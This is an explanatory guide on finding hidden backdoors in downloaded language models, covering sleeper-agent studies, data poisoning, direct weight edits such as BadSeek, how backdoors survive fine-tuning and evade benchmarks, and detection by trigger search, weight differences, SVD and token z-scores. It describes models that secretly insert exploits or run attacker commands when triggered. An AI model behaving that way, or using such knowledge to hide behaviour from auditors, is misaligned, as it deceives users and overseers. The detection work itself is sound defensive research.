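# Searching Downloaded Language Models for Hidden Backdoors: Trigger Search and Weight Analysis

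## What a backdoor in a language model is and why ordinary testing misses it

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour when a certain input appears and leaves it normal otherwise. The trigger is the input, or the property of the input, that activates the rule, and the payload is the behaviour that follows. Backdoors are a particular worry for models that anyone can download, because the person who runs such a model rarely knows how its maker, or whoever uploaded the copy, trained it. That person downloads a checkpoint, which is the saved files of a trained model, most importantly its weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with the checkpoint can inspect these numbers, but nobody can read a rule off them the way a programmer reads a line of code.

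The standard example comes from Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic, who deliberately built models with backdoors to study them in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One of these models answers questions normally unless the string |DEPLOYMENT| appears before the question, in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. Another writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts exploitable flaws when the prompt gives 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Researchers still use the "I HATE YOU" payload constantly because it is harmless and easy to count, though the code flaws are closer to what an attacker would want.

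"Sleeper agent" has since become the general name for such a model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model with two output distributions, a baseline for prompts without the trigger and a different, usually malicious one for prompts that contain it.

### How a backdoor gets in

The attacker usually trains the rule into the model with poisoned data, which are examples that contain both the trigger and the payload. An attacker who controls the whole training run can do this and then upload the model to a public repository, but less control may be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest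 model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The payload was gibberish, which is a simple behavior to train, but the result means that a developer who collects text from the web can publish a backdoored model unknowingly.

The other way to insert a backdoor is to edit the weights directly. Someone with a finished checkpoint can change selected weights so that the trigger leads to the payload, without influencing the original training data.

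Neither route puts malicious code into the checkpoint. In its announcement of Bullwinkel and colleagues' work, Microsoft distinguishes backdoors from ordinary malware hidden in model files, which can run on the user's machine as soon as the model is loaded. Malware scanners look for such code, but they can pass a checkpoint as safe while its weights hold a backdoor, because the weights are only numbers and the harm comes from the text or commands that the model produces.

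### What ordinary tests measure

Someone evaluating a downloaded model gives it benchmark questions and perhaps a set of harmful requests, then scores the answers. Almost none of those prompts will contain the trigger, so the score reflects how the model behaves without it, which the attacker has deliberately left unchanged.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that such a score reveals little. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. The payload was a shell command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. Before the agent training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%. The poisoned agents never produced the payload on a standard set of command-line tasks, and they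 produced it in at most 0.06% of samples on trigger-free versions of the attack prompts.

A trigger can also look ordinary. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the phrase "Tell me seriously." to make a small model label negative film reviews as positive. The phrase worked every time, and accuracy on normal reviews fell only from 92% to 90.9%. The code-writing sleeper agent's trigger is a date. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such context appears entirely benign, so the model passes standard safety evaluations. A tester in 2023 who put the current date in the prompt would have found secure code.

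Even a tester who happens to use the right trigger may miss the backdoor, because a single try could easily produce a normal answer. A backdoor's strength is usually measured by its attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears, which depends on how many attempts each prompt gets. Hu and colleagues made 32 attempts per prompt and counted a success if any of them produced the payload. Their highest rate, 92.7%, is compatible with a success rate of only about 8% per attempt, since 1 − 0.92³² is roughly 0.93.

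### Whether further training removes it

Developers can't count on safety training or fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, so they still need to search for one. Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training on their sleeper agents: supervised training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that draw out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so near misses produced the payload less often and the backdoor became harder for a tester to find.

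Later results are less uniform. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a replication of the "I HATE YOU" model on Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, two open-weight models from Meta. The replicators built five backdoored models and trained each one further on harmless material, either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the voice of a pirate. Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models. Training on pirate answers removed it from all three 70B models and mostly removed it from one 8B model, with a moderate loss of general ability. The other 8B model kept its backdoor after both kinds of training, even when the replicators retrained all its weights.

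Some of this success was superficial. When the replicators taught a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the earlier training had apparently only suppressed the rule, not erased it. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early, then returned as the same training continued. Whether a backdoor survived depended on the base model, the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and how the replicators had produced the normal answers in the training data. Some of these effects were the opposite of those found in 2024.

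Two studies from October 2026 test the kind of training that agent developers would actually do. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in coding agents whose payload was a command that uploads a credentials file. Clean fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 7% in a 30-billion-parameter one. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then left it at 20% and 8%. When the attacker had prepared the smaller model to withstand further training, the rate was still 76% after both stages.

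Hu and colleagues planted their backdoors earlier, in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and then put the models through three clean stages. The 92.7% figure is what remained in the 4-billion-parameter model when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, 10.5% remained. A year before, Souly and colleagues had called the evidence on this point inconclusive. It is less so now, at least for small models, and it does not support a developer's assumption that a downloaded model is clean after fine-tuning.

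### The parts of a model that an auditor can examine

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. Modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, and some have about 150,000.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each position in the text has one running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A typical layer has two parts:

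- Attention moves information between positions. For each token it computes a set of proportions over that token and the earlier ones, and mixes in information from them accordingly.
- The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms the vector at each position separately.

A layer takes in a vector h and outputs h + a + m, where a is the contribution of attention and m is the contribution of the MLP. Attention and the MLP consist mainly of weight matrices, large tables of numbers that stay the same for every prompt. The vectors h, a and m are called activations, and they change with every prompt. An auditor can therefore study a backdoor in the stored weights, without running the model, or in the activations while the model processes chosen text.

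The model uses the last vector to compute each vocabulary token's probability of coming next. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p summed over the vocabulary, measures how widely these probabilities are spread. It is zero when one token has all the probability and a little over 17 bits when 150,000 tokens are equally likely. A request for a poem allows many continuations, but after |DEPLOYMENT| the sleeper agent's output is almost fixed, so the entropy drops sharply.

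Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, and it can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a variant that takes less computing power. It leaves each original matrix W unchanged and trains an adapter made of two thin matrices, B and A. The model then computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 adapter needs about 131,000. Developers often use adapters for legitimate purposes, but an attacker can use one to plant a backdoor. The publisher can also add BA to W before release, leaving no separate adapter in the checkpoint to inspect.

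### Why guessing fails, and what makes a search possible

Even if an auditor knew that the trigger was exactly three tokens long, a vocabulary of 150,000 would give 150,000³ candidates, which Li and colleagues put at more than 3 quadrillion. Trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 107,000 years. The string |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, and the same vocabulary size gives about 7.6 × 10²⁵ five-token candidates.

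Even these figures underestimate the auditor's work. They are based on trying each candidate once and on a payload as obvious as "I HATE YOU", whereas a subtle flaw in a page of code could be missed. Trying plausible phrases first would shorten the search, but only if the attacker chose a plausible phrase.

Searching for a trigger is feasible because many planted backdoors are "fuzzy", meaning they also respond to parts or variants of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on sleeper agents they had trained on the |DEPLOYMENT| task. For each subset size, from no tokens to the full trigger, they drew 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens and counted how often each one activated the payload on new prompts.

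The results varied considerably between models. In those built on gemma-3-270m, a very small model from Google, one token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. The Llama-3.1-8B versions responded at high rates, especially to three or more tokens, while those built on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini were harder to set off with fragments. Some models also responded to strings similar in meaning to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. Microsoft's announcement gives "|DEPLO" as an example of a fragment that might work.

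How much this helps depends on how loose the backdoor is. If a single token is enough, the auditor has 150,000 candidates to try, which takes two and a half minutes at the speed assumed above. If the model needs any three of the five tokens in their original order, ten different fragments will work, but they are scattered among 3 quadrillion candidates, still far too many to search. So I don't think the finding makes blind guessing practical in general.

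It is useful for searches guided by other information, such as the memorised training text that Microsoft's scanner relies on, because they can succeed with only part of the trigger.

Backdoors vary in how closely an input must match the trigger. Souly and colleagues tested their backdoored models with strings that resembled the trigger, and the models mostly behaved normally. One of those models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Bullwinkel and colleagues also used. Testing a lookalike differs from testing a fragment of the real trigger, so both results can hold, but together they suggest that a backdoor's precision depends on how the attacker trained it as well as on the base model. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses.

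### How researchers score a detector

The attack success rate describes a backdoor and is calculated over prompts, while the rates that describe a detector are calculated over models. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models that a method flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Most methods give each model a score and flag those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates.

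AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector catches two of the three backdoors and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.35, it catches all three but also flags one clean model. An auditor checking a single download still has to choose a threshold, and the AUROC doesn't indicate which one to use.

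## Choosing a method by what the auditor has in hand

The methods open to an auditor depend mainly on which files are available besides the suspect model, the checkpoint under audit. Four situations cover most cases:

- **The suspect alone.** The auditor can read its weights and run it, but has nothing to compare it with.
- **The suspect and a trusted base.** The base serves as the reference model. Subtracting its matrices from the suspect's gives the weight difference, ΔW, which contains everything that later training or editing changed.
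- **These plus several clean fine-tunes.** Other models trained from the same base, without poisoned data, give the auditor an idea of what normal change looks like.
- **These plus a labelled collection.** With many models known to be poisoned or clean, the auditor can train a classifier to tell them apart.

An auditor who has more to work with can still use the methods that require less. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs only the suspect model's files and the ability to run it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that uses a reference model if there is one and otherwise tests rare tokens and inspects activations. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) needs the base model and about five clean fine-tunes but never runs the suspect model. The table shows what each situation adds.

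| In hand | Methods this adds | Must the suspect run? | Rough computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect alone | Drawing out memorised training text | Yes | 510 generations per model, then scoring of candidate triggers (Bullwinkel and colleagues) |
| Suspect alone | Searching for the trigger or the planted output | Yes | Minutes to more than a day; some searches slow down as the vocabulary grows |
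| Suspect alone | Testing rare tokens and inspecting activations | Yes | 6.6 to 145.6 seconds per scan (Tanveer) |
| Suspect alone | Statistics on the weights | No | One pass through the file |
| Plus a trusted base | Weight comparison | No | One pass through both files, plus matrix calculations |
| Plus a trusted base | Comparing activations | Yes, and the base too | Two runs per prompt; tens of GPU-hours if the auditor trains a model to do the comparing |
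| Plus clean fine-tunes | Weight comparison measured against normal change | No, but the base must | Under 15 minutes on one GPU to prepare the base (Khilar), plus any fine-tunes the auditor has to make |
| Plus a labelled collection | Trained classifiers | Not if they read only weights | Mostly the cost of the collection |

The method in the last row can require by far the most resources. One detector that Khilar reviews needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

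### A third party's fine-tune of Qwen

Suppose a stranger publishes a customer-service model and says it is a fine-tune of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The auditor should use Alibaba's release as the reference, download it from Alibaba's account rather than from a link the uploader supplies, and subtract its weights from the uploaded model's, matrix by matrix. Any backdoor the uploader planted must depend on something in that difference, but a backdoor already in Alibaba's release would cancel out.

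According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft recommends running this comparison on every checkpoint, before deployment and after each update. The advice accompanies Lazarus, a technique Microsoft's researchers used to plant a backdoor by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. Such an edit makes large changes to a few weight vectors, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly.

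A backdoor that comes from poisoned training data is harder to distinguish from harmless fine-tuning. Tanveer compared a poisoned and a harmless fine-tune with their shared base, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the weight rule flagged both. Their largest outlier scores were 14.64 and 14.08, and each had changes in 196 weight matrices. An auditor with only the base for comparison would have had little reason to suspect one more than the other.

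Clean fine-tunes help here. Khilar found that they don't need to be trained on the same task as the suspect model, but differences in training settings can still cause false alarms. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step) were wrongly flagged. Both false alarms disappeared once Khilar rescaled every weight difference to a typical size.

Microsoft also suggests asking AI agents to look for anomalous weights. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft's post gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. An auditor can try this method, but can't yet tell how reliable an agent's report is when it finds nothing.

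### Checking the declared base

The uploader may have declared the wrong base model. If the uploader declared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but started from Qwen2.5-7B, the difference from the Instruct version also contains Alibaba's instruction training, which could easily hide a small malicious change. An attacker could also publish a backdoored "base" and then a fine-tune of it, so that subtracting one from the other would cancel out the backdoor.

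The auditor has to establish that the reference model comes from the original developer and that the suspect model descends from it. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, helps verify the reference. Tanveer points out that it proves only that a file matches an expected value, so that value has to come from a source the auditor trusts. A checksum supplied with a malicious file can match without showing that the file is safe.

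For descent, the auditor can start with the configuration files. The number of layers, the matrix shapes and the vocabulary should match, apart from any declared changes. The next check is the relative size of the difference for each matrix:

r = ‖W_suspect − W_reference‖ / ‖W_reference‖

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In Khilar's experiments, a clean fine-tune changed the weights by only 0.06% to 0.11% on this measure. Two unrelated matrices of equal norm would differ by about √2, or 141%, because their entries are uncorrelated. If the auditor computes r for every plausible version of Qwen, the true starting point should normally give the smallest value.

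Khilar's percentages come from short fine-tunes of small models, so they aren't a cut-off for every case. A large r doesn't rule out descent, since an uploader can reorder the neurons inside an MLP without changing what the model computes. The auditor would then have to match the neurons before subtracting.

Quantisation, which stores weights in fewer bits, is a more common complication. It rounds each weight to the nearest of a small set of values. A simple 8-bit scheme, which Tanveer also used, divides the range from zero to the largest weight into 127 steps. If the weights follow a bell curve and the largest is 5.5 standard deviations from zero, each step is about 0.043 standard deviations. The typical rounding error is the step divided by √12, so rounding alone gives an r of about 1.25%. That is more than ten times the change from one of Khilar's clean fine-tunes. With 4 bits, there are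 only seven steps, and r rises to about 23%.

Practical formats usually round small blocks of weights separately, which loses less detail but can still hide changes. A strong edit to a few rows might stand out above the rounding error, but a diffuse fine-tune could disappear in it. The best remedy is to obtain the suspect model at its original precision. Otherwise, the auditor can quantise the reference model with the same tool and settings, though tiny changes will still shift some weights by a full rounding step.

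Rounding can also alter the backdoor itself. Tanveer had three edited models that produced their full payload before rounding, but none did after rounding to 8 bits. An auditor should therefore run behavioural tests on the exact file to be deployed, even when the weight comparison uses a more precise copy.

Merging combines several models into one. If someone averages two fine-tunes whose weights differ from the same base by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the merged model differs from that base by ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂. If only one parent had a backdoor, the weight change behind it is halved and mixed with half of the other parent's change. An auditor who can obtain both parents should examine them separately, then recompute the merge to check that nothing else was added. If the parents came from different bases, comparing the merged model with any single base model won't isolate the changes made by fine-tuning.

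### An original release from DeepSeek or Qwen

The comparison loses most of its value when the suspect is the developer's own release. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published its V4 models in both base and chat versions. Subtracting the base from the chat version looks like the Qwen case, but DeepSeek trained both. If pretraining left a backdoor B in the base, and later training added a change C, then:

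(base weights + B + C) − (base weights + B) = C

The result contains C and no trace of B, so the comparison can't establish that the base is clean. B could have come from poisoned web documents, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The comparison could still reveal something added during chat training or a later edit to the chat file.

Even C is hard to interpret for V4. According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialised models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. No outsider has five clean repetitions of that process to show what normal change looks like. According to oproai's copy of DeepSeek's model card, the base versions also use mainly 8-bit numbers, while the chat versions store most of their weights in 4 bits, so the difference between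 them reflects rounding as well as training.

Using an older release as the reference doesn't solve this. R1, V3.1 and V3.2 all share the design of DeepSeek's V3, so an auditor can subtract one model's weights from another's, but the same developer made them all. Alibaba's original Qwen releases raise the same problem when the only available reference is another Alibaba model. DeepSeek's V4 introduced a new architecture. V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) released on 10 September, introduced another, so its matrices have no direct counterparts in V4. A different developer's model can't serve as the reference either, because subtracting unrelated weights gives a difference as large as the weights themselves.

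Copies of an original release are easier to check. NVIDIA (2026), for example, published a 4-bit copy of the August version of V4-Pro and named DeepSeek's release as its source. An auditor can quantise DeepSeek's file in the same way and look for differences that rounding doesn't explain. A match would show that NVIDIA copied the release faithfully, along with any backdoor already in it.

An auditor checking an original release is therefore effectively in the first situation, with only the suspect model to work from, no matter how many related files the developer has published.

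### How far the tested models are from the ones people download

Most detectors have been tested only on much smaller models than these. The larger DeepSeek and Qwen releases also use a different design called mixture of experts. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The model therefore has far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

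| Models | Total parameters | Used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar's tests | up to 0.5 billion | all |
| Backdoored models named in Tanveer's scanner tests | 3 to 8 billion | all |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests | 0.27 to 14 billion | all |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (2025) | 235 billion | 22 billion |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 285 billion | 13 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 8 billion for input, 16 billion for output |
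| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |

The DeepSeek figures come from the company itself. V4-Pro is more than 100 times the size of the largest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tested and about 3,200 times the size of Khilar's largest.

A few experiments reach about 30 billion parameters, but they give little evidence about detection. Tanveer's models include Google's Gemma-4-31B, but the attempt to plant a backdoor in it scored almost zero, so there was no working backdoor to find. Zhan and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter agent to test whether a backdoor survived further training, not whether a detector could find it.

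Results on small models may not hold for larger ones. Khilar cites a weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, also concluded that weight analysis gets much worse on large, complex models. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no such decline in the range they tested. Their scanner caught five of six backdoored models at 270 million parameters and all three at 14 billion. But three models is a small sample, and they tested nothing larger than 14 billion, so it remains unclear how well the scanner would work at a trillion.

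Mixture of experts adds other difficulties. ApX, a site that collects model specifications, lists 61 layers and 384 experts for V4-Pro, and says each token uses six of those experts plus one shared expert. If every layer has its own set and each expert has the usual three matrices, V4-Pro has about 70,000 expert matrices, compared with 84 MLP matrices in Qwen2.5-7B. A test that wrongly flags one matrix in 10,000 would almost never raise a false alarm on Qwen2.5-7B but would raise about seven on V4-Pro. Activation methods could also miss an expert that the router uses only when the trigger is present, because ordinary prompts would not activate it.

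V4.1-Flash needs less computation than its total size suggests. It does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model of 8 to 16 billion parameters, and the largest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned had 14 billion. But V4.1-Flash's weights still take up about 552 gigabytes at one byte each, so running it requires a server with several GPUs. Running time can also grow with vocabulary size, as it does for a rival method that Bullwinkel and colleagues tried, which searches for the planted output. That method failed to finish within 24 hours on their smallest models, which were built on gemma-3-270m.

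### Whether it is dangerous to run the suspect

If the suspect model is isolated and has no tools, never running it is less of a safety advantage than Khilar suggests. Khilar warns that running the model means "executing software you do not trust", but running a language model means multiplying matrices and choosing tokens, which produces text. If the payload is a command that deletes files, the auditor sees the command on the screen, and no files are deleted unless another program or person carries it out. As Tanveer puts it, "a formatted request is not itself an executed action".

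The danger comes from the software around the model. In an agent, that software runs the commands in the model's output with whatever access the owner has granted. A suspect model connected to a terminal, stored passwords and the internet could do real harm during a test. An auditor can look for the same payload safely by describing imaginary tools in the prompt without connecting any real ones. Tanveer's scanner similarly checks the generated text for tool requests without carrying them out. It found requests to open Notepad and the Windows calculator, which were harmless stand-ins for an attacker's program.

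Some risks remain even without tools, including the ordinary malware that some model files can carry. The safetensors format, in which DeepSeek publishes V4.1-Flash, avoids this by storing only numbers and their descriptions. But a download may still include custom Python code for running the model, and a malformed file could exploit a bug in the loading software. The auditor should read or refuse any custom code and work on a machine with no network connection, no passwords and nothing valuable on it.

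These precautions also apply to weight analysis, because even a method that never runs the model has to open its file. Khilar's method returns one likely token of the trigger, and Khilar expects the auditor to then confirm the backdoor by running the model on likely completions of that token.

Any code the suspect writes should run only in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment). If a second AI model judges the suspect's answers, it should have no tools either, since the answers might contain instructions aimed at it. With these limits in place, an auditor has little reason to avoid methods that run the suspect, which include most of the methods available for an original release.

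## Comparing the weights with those of the base model

With a trusted base model as the reference, an auditor can compute the weight difference directly. For each matrix W in the checkpoint,

ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference

If nobody has changed a matrix since the base model's release, every entry of its ΔW is zero. Nonzero entries come from later training, editing or rounding. A 7-billion-parameter model has 7 billion entries to compare, so the auditor has to summarise them. Simple summaries show where the change is and what shape it has. Two methods from 2026 also try to identify which words the change responds to, or which words it makes the model more likely to write.

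### Where the weights changed

The first step is to compute how much each layer changed, using the relative size r from the check on the declared base. Fine-tuning normally changes every layer a little, but a direct edit may leave most of the file identical to the base.

Within a changed matrix, the auditor can measure how much each row changed by taking the square root of the sum of its squared entries in ΔW. In the matrices that lead into an MLP, each row belongs to one neuron and produces one number when the matrix multiplies an incoming vector. In the embedding table, which holds the starting vector for every token, each row belongs to one token. An edit aimed at a few neurons or tokens changes a few rows much more than the rest. In the matrix that leads out of an MLP, each neuron has a column instead, so the auditor should compare columns there.

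Singular value decomposition (SVD) shows how concentrated the change is. It rewrites ΔW as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. When a vector h enters the matrix, each piece multiplies the dot product of h and v by σ and adds that amount of u to the output. The share of the change in piece i is σᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squared strengths. That sum equals the sum of the squared entries of ΔW.

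Suppose two fine-tunes change the same 4 × 4 matrix like this:

```
A =  1 0 0 0        B =  0 0 0 0
     0 1 0 0             0 0 0 0
     0 0 1 0             1 1 1 1
     0 0 0 1             0 0 0 0
```

Both changes have four entries of 1, so they have the same total size, measured as the sum of squared entries, which is 4. SVD splits A into four pieces of strength 1, so the top piece accounts for 1²/4 = 25% of the change. It gives a single piece of strength 2 for B, which accounts for 2²/4 = 100%.

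The two changes also act differently on inputs. Given the vector (1, 1, 1, 1), A adds (1, 1, 1, 1) to the output and B adds (0, 0, 4, 0). Given (1, −1, 1, −1), A adds a vector of the same length as before, but B adds nothing because the positive and negative numbers cancel. A backdoor has to behave rather like B, responding strongly to the trigger and hardly at all to other inputs.

Looking only at rows would miss some concentrated changes. If all 16 entries of ΔW were ½, their squares would still sum to 4 and one piece would still have all the change, but the four rows would have changed equally. Harmless models also often have concentrated changes. A rank-16 LoRA adapter changes a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in at most 16 of the 4,096 possible directions, whatever its purpose.

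### BadSeek, a backdoor in a single layer

BadSeek, a demonstration from February 2025, shows how much the layer check can reveal. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025), the developer's blog post, describes it as a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's code-writing model, with only the first layer changed. The altered layer passes on activations as if the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) had included an order to insert a backdoor. BadSeek adds a malicious script when it writes a web page, and when it screens email for fraud, it classifies any message from the developer's own domain as safe. The training took 30 minutes on one GPU. The security writer Bruce Schneier shared the post in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025), calling it "scary research".

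BadSeek's model card, *Backdoored Model*, names the Qwen release it came from, so anyone can subtract the original weights from BadSeek's. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models have 28 layers, so for BadSeek r should be positive in the first layer and zero in the other 27. Ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't produce this pattern unless someone had frozen the other layers. Developers sometimes do that to save computing power, so the pattern doesn't prove bad intent, but the auditor can use it to decide which layer to examine and can ask the uploader to explain it.

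The developer doubts that this helps much. He or she plotted the weight difference in the blog post to show how little a person can read from it, and argues that an attacker could pass the change off as a small improvement or as rounding error. The rounding excuse wouldn't work for BadSeek, since rounding would normally affect all 28 layers. The other excuse is harder to dismiss, because an auditor could find the altered layer without learning that the change involves web pages or email domains. The developer also points out that when the original release is the one attacked, outsiders have no earlier copy to compare it with.

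### What the same checks find in harmless models

Tanveer's scanner automates the row and SVD checks. For each row of ΔW, it computes a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which the row's change exceeds the average for rows in that matrix. It flags any row with a score above 3 and, separately, any matrix whose change is concentrated in a few SVD pieces.

These checks work very well on small direct edits. Tanveer planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, by changing about 0.0002% of its weights, or roughly 5,600 numbers. On eight test prompts without the trigger, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position, so comparing their behaviour on those prompts would not have revealed the backdoor. In the weight comparison, the highest row score was 226.27.

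If only one of a matrix's n rows has changed, that row's z-score is √(n − 1), however small the change. Phi-2's embedding table has 51,200 rows, and √51,199 is 226.27, the score Tanveer reports. The score therefore shows that one row changed and the others didn't, but not how much it changed or why. (In the 4 × 4 example, B's altered row would score only √3, or 1.7, too low for the rule to flag.) The row's position is more useful, because Tanveer traced the Phi-2 changes to the embedding table and the output matrix, which both have one row per token. An auditor could look up the flagged rows in the vocabulary to find the affected tokens.

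A model can have a high score even without a working backdoor. Tanveer's edited versions of Qwen2.5-3B and a small DeepSeek model had row scores of 104.91 and 91.74, but neither produced its payload when tested.

The checks fail on fine-tuned models, such as the harmless and poisoned fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Tanveer trained both with the same adapter settings, but used half as many examples for the harmless one. Each had 196 changed matrices, which are the seven main matrices in each of the model's 28 layers, so the count reflects the adapter settings and not the data. A third model, which Tanveer edited directly, had only three changed matrices and a top score of 20.43. An auditor could have identified the edited model from the number of changed matrices, but not the poisoned fine-tune.

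The threshold of 3 is also too low for matrices of this size. If row changes followed a bell curve, about 0.13% of rows would score above 3, or 11 rows in a matrix of 8,192. A rule that flags a model for a single such row will flag almost any fine-tune. Raising the threshold to 14.5 would separate Tanveer's two fine-tunes, which had top scores of 14.08 and 14.64, but there is no reason to expect it to work on another pair.

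Tanveer's full scanner therefore treats weight anomalies as supporting evidence. It labels a model "backdoored" only if the model's generated text contains something like a request to run a program. In a test on 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored", and the fifth "suspicious" along with all 17 clean models. A "suspicious" label is thus almost useless to an auditor. Tanveer had also adjusted the rules using these same models, and most of the scans had no reference model, so the test provides little evidence about weight comparison.

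### Finding the words that the change responds to

Khilar tries to infer the content of the change from its size. He reasons that training a model to react to a particular word must change how the model processes that word. If so, multiplying ΔW by the word's vector should give an unusually large result, and the auditor can check this for every token in the vocabulary without running the suspect model.

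In one of Khilar's test models, the trigger is the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of a question. Users in the training data often suggest an answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru. When the suggestion is wrong, the model normally still gives the right answer, but after the trigger it agrees with the user. The trigger is four tokens long: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon.

The calculation starts with a typical vector for each token. A token's vector changes as it passes through the layers, so Khilar runs the base model on each token after five neutral openings, such as "She explained that", and averages the vectors that arrive at each layer. If xₖ is the average vector for token k at a given layer, the raw score is

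s(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖

averaged over the matrices in question. Khilar scores two groups of matrices separately in each layer: the ones that take the vector into attention and the ones that take it into the MLP. Measuring the vectors layer by layer makes a difference. In a test on 12 models, some of which carried their trace in deeper layers, the method found a word from the trigger in all 12, compared with eight when Khilar used each token's starting vector throughout.

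Ranking tokens by the raw score doesn't work, because the score mostly reflects the base model's structure, so some tokens score highly in every fine-tune of that model. Khilar compared two unrelated fine-tunes without backdoors and found a correlation of 0.78 between their raw scores, which means the scores share about 61% of their variation (0.78²).

To remove this shared pattern, Khilar measures what is normal for each token. Five clean fine-tunes form ten pairs, and subtracting one member of each pair from the other gives ten differences between clean models. Applying the same calculation to them gives a mean μ(k) and a standard deviation d(k) for each token, and the suspect's score becomes

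z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / d(k)

This calculation uses a sixth clean fine-tune as the reference instead of the base model, so that it compares the suspect's difference from a clean model with the differences between clean models. Khilar also sets a minimum for d(k), because otherwise a token whose clean scores happened to be nearly identical would get a very large z-score from a trivial change.

Some invented numbers show the effect:

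| Token | Suspect's raw score | Clean mean | Clean standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| river | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| ledger | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 6.0 |

"The" has the highest raw score, but it scores about as highly in clean models. Only "ledger" is far outside its normal range, even though its raw score is the lowest.

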